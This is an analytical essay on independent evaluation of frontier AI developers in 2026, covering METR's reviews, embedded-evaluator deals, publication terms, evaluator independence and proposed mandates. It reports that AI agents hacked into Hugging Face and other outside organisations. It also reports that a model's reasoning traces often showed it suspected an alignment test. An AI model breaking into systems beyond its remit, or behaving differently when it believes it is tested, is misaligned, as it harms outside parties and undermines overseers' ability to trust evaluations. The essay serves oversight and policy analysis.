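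By 2026, an outside reviewer could publicly disagree with a laboratory. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on unpublished material from Anthropic, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and told readers to rely on the original. Readers can therefore see what the reviewers thought before the company responded.

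That May, OpenAI said it hoped its guidance for outside evaluators would inform national and international standards. Since GPT-5, it had also been giving METR and Apollo Research its models' reasoning traces, the records of their intermediate thinking. These traces mattered in an evaluation of GPT-5.5 because the scores alone would have looked too reassuring. Apollo led the model to believe that a high score might cause its developers to remove abilities or block its release, and the model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these samples, and none of the comparison samples, the traces showed signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

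### The promise to embed evaluators

Pressure for outside checks grew in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knew about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. This is truer of Anthropic, which found its breaches months later by searching its own records. Hugging Face's own security team had noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents.

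On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI made a similar promise within days. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff. They can also check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, which no benchmark score can show.

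Later that month, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The one-page accord is voluntary. It doesn't explain how the reviews should work, so a company could probably satisfy it without running any outside benchmark.

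Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will test models and their safeguards, try to make models misbehave, and assess their alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The partnership is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, so Anthropic can use other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

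Accenture's independence is open to question. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers signed a public letter that set minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists three of them: frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and its pay should not depend on its findings.

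Accenture appears to fail the second condition. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, which planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. A consulting firm that sells services built on Claude could lose business if its own evaluators found Claude unsafe. Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation directly, though it says the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. But Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, which a small evaluator might not be.

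METR funds the work itself and takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An evaluator that turns down payment can also depend on a laboratory for access. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that companies have given METR access to models and free usage, which it also uses for research and engineering.

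### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The report relies on two unnamed people who knew about the negotiations. The companies were reportedly worried that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

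Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports and said it only redacted confidential information. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but they give a laboratory a lot of power if it decides what counts as confidential.

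Ten days later, Anthropic published more generous terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
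| Third | Roughly an employee's | Same as the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says the two sides set these categories in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

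SecureBio helped build the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic uses in its threshold decisions. It still needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, so supplying a test that a laboratory relies on evidently doesn't give its builder the right to publish freely about that laboratory. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

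In November, OpenAI announced its own terms with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that these terms fall well short of the promised employee-like access. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can interview and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. METR's assessment will be narrower than it had proposed.

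The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to be careful with the magazine's conclusions. The restrictions themselves are fairly specific, and OpenAI acknowledged the narrower METR assessment in a footnote. Goodfire's agreement seems to cover a different kind of work. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor training and improve its models' alignment, so it would be assessing a product it also helps to fix.

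Staff also have to feel free to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But an employee who is unsure may well keep quiet, whatever the terms of the contract with the evaluators.

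### Who should control access, payment and publication

The laboratories limit what evaluators see and publish mainly to keep their systems secure, protect trade secrets, and avoid spreading information that could help someone do harm. Anthropic withholds customer data and legally privileged material even from METR. It also restricts details of its models' architecture, partly because evaluators may work for other companies.

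These reasons have some merit. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want much stricter auditing, agree that many details about safety and security should stay confidential. They recommend showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Secrecy can still keep readers from checking an important claim. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and might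 show others how to go faster.

That is a reasonable argument for hiding how Anthropic trains its models. It is a much weaker argument for hiding a benchmark score on a model anyone can use, since a rival could pay for access and run the test itself. Unreleased models are a harder case, because competitors can learn from their scores what a company is about to launch.

An evaluator may also censor itself. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days at the company, but the work took six days over three visits. The researchers got more complete records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received, but admitted that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.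 A laboratory that decides whether evaluators are invited back can have this effect without threatening anyone.

Kalkar and colleagues propose taking these decisions away from the laboratories. Before testing, the evaluator would write down its question, its methods and the information it needs, and an oversight body would check that the request was proportionate. If the company objected, it would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. Evaluators could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

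Companies would pay into a compulsory fund, and the fund's administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. The researchers cite the 2008 financial crisis as a warning about letting companies choose their own evaluators. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

A laboratory could do the same with evaluators. Suppose five evaluators each have a 70% chance of noticing that a model is dangerous, and their mistakes are independent. If an administrator assigns one at random, the model has a 30% chance of passing. If the laboratory can privately try all five and publish only a favorable report, the model fails only if all five notice the danger. The probability of that is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the model's chance of passing rises to 83%. Real evaluators would often miss the same problems, which would reduce the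 laboratory's advantage but not eliminate it.

Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, regardless of what they found. Paying them more for finding more faults would reward exaggeration.

Under the proposal, the company and the oversight body would get the full report. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations, along with combined findings from many evaluations. A detailed benchmark score could therefore remain confidential even in a system designed to be independent of the laboratories.

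The plan's weakness is that it relies on bodies that mostly don't exist yet or have no authority over AI evaluation: an oversight body, a fund administrator, an arbitrator, and organisations to certify evaluators and validate their methods. For the next few years, the rules will probably come from contracts like Anthropic's with METR, so it matters a lot whether other evaluators can get the same terms.

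### Purchasing rules and other rewards

A government could also require outside evaluation as a condition of buying a model, which might persuade a laboratory that would otherwise refuse. Brundage and colleagues propose adding audits to public purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. They also want governments to require their frontier AI suppliers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

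Kalkar and colleagues want private companies to include outside evaluation in their own purchasing decisions. Buyers often need to know different things than developers do. A school choosing an AI tutor needs to know how that product works with its pupils, which it can't learn from the underlying model's score.

A purchaser may also lack the information that evaluators need. Michigan's unemployment agency used an algorithm that relied on data from an outside supplier, FAST Enterprises. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely data. A purchasing rule that requires an evaluation must therefore also require the developer to cooperate. The EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose AI models to give certain information to companies that build on their models, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar duty towards evaluators.

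Companies that pass an evaluation in Connecticut's voluntary pilot can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This could appeal to companies that expect to be sued, but it also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient approved evaluator.

### Whether mandates would bring benchmark adoption

A laboratory that faces an annual audit needs evidence that its risks are under control, and an auditor with several clients has good reason to reuse its tests. If a good virology test cost $1 million to build, for example, using it in eight audits would bring the cost down to $125,000 per audit. Freedman and Hadfield expect the FRONTIER AI Act to create a market for this kind of expertise, and eventually for insurance based on it, though Freedman is not a neutral forecaster because he runs Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification.

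But a mandated audit need not produce a benchmark result. METR's critique of Anthropic's February report examined whether the report's argument supported its conclusion. An Illinois auditor might do the same, interview some staff, and look at tests that the laboratory chose and ran itself. If the audit report then stays confidential, the audit does not help any outside benchmark get adopted.

Advocates of mandates can reply that auditors won't be able to work this way for long, because regulators will want to compare companies. The Frontier Model Forum says the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare, and lists shared evaluation frameworks and benchmarks as work still to be done. Kalkar and colleagues want a standards body to approve testing methods and would spend part of the compulsory fund on methods that every evaluator could use. The FRONTIER AI Act would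 have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop evaluation frameworks and standards.

All of this is still a prediction. None of these proposals names a public benchmark that a standard has adopted. The two recent international AI standards that Kalkar and colleagues suggest building on cover how to carry out an impact assessment and what certification bodies must do, so a company could follow both without running an outsider's test.

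A standard would also have to control how laboratories run a benchmark. OpenAI's guidance cites a UK government test of hacking skill in which raising a model's computing budget tenfold improved its performance by up to 59%. A laboratory that wanted a reassuring result could stop the model early. OpenAI therefore wants standards, not just its own guidance, to require evaluators to report such settings.

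For some dangers, it also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success:

expected cost per success = cost per attempt / chance of success

If a model completes a cyberattack in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, an attacker can expect to pay $2,500 per success. A regulator who saw only the 2% success rate might think the model was harmless.

It is also unclear whether any current test deserves legal force. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that a test's results are informative outside its specific settings. Kalkar and colleagues would begin with requirements that evaluators can already measure reliably and add others as the methods improve. This is more sensible than waiting for perfect tests, but it could leave the least understood dangers without requirements for years.

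Even if auditors settle on shared tests, they may choose private ones to avoid contamination. Mandates would then help outsiders who license secret tasks to auditors more than those who post datasets online for laboratories to use.

On balance, mandates are much more likely to increase the use of outside evaluators than the use of any particular benchmark. A benchmark builder's best opportunity probably comes after a law passes, when agencies and evaluators have to choose methods. In California, for example, organisations that want state approval will need to document how they test AI systems, and a builder could offer them a finished benchmark with evidence that it works.
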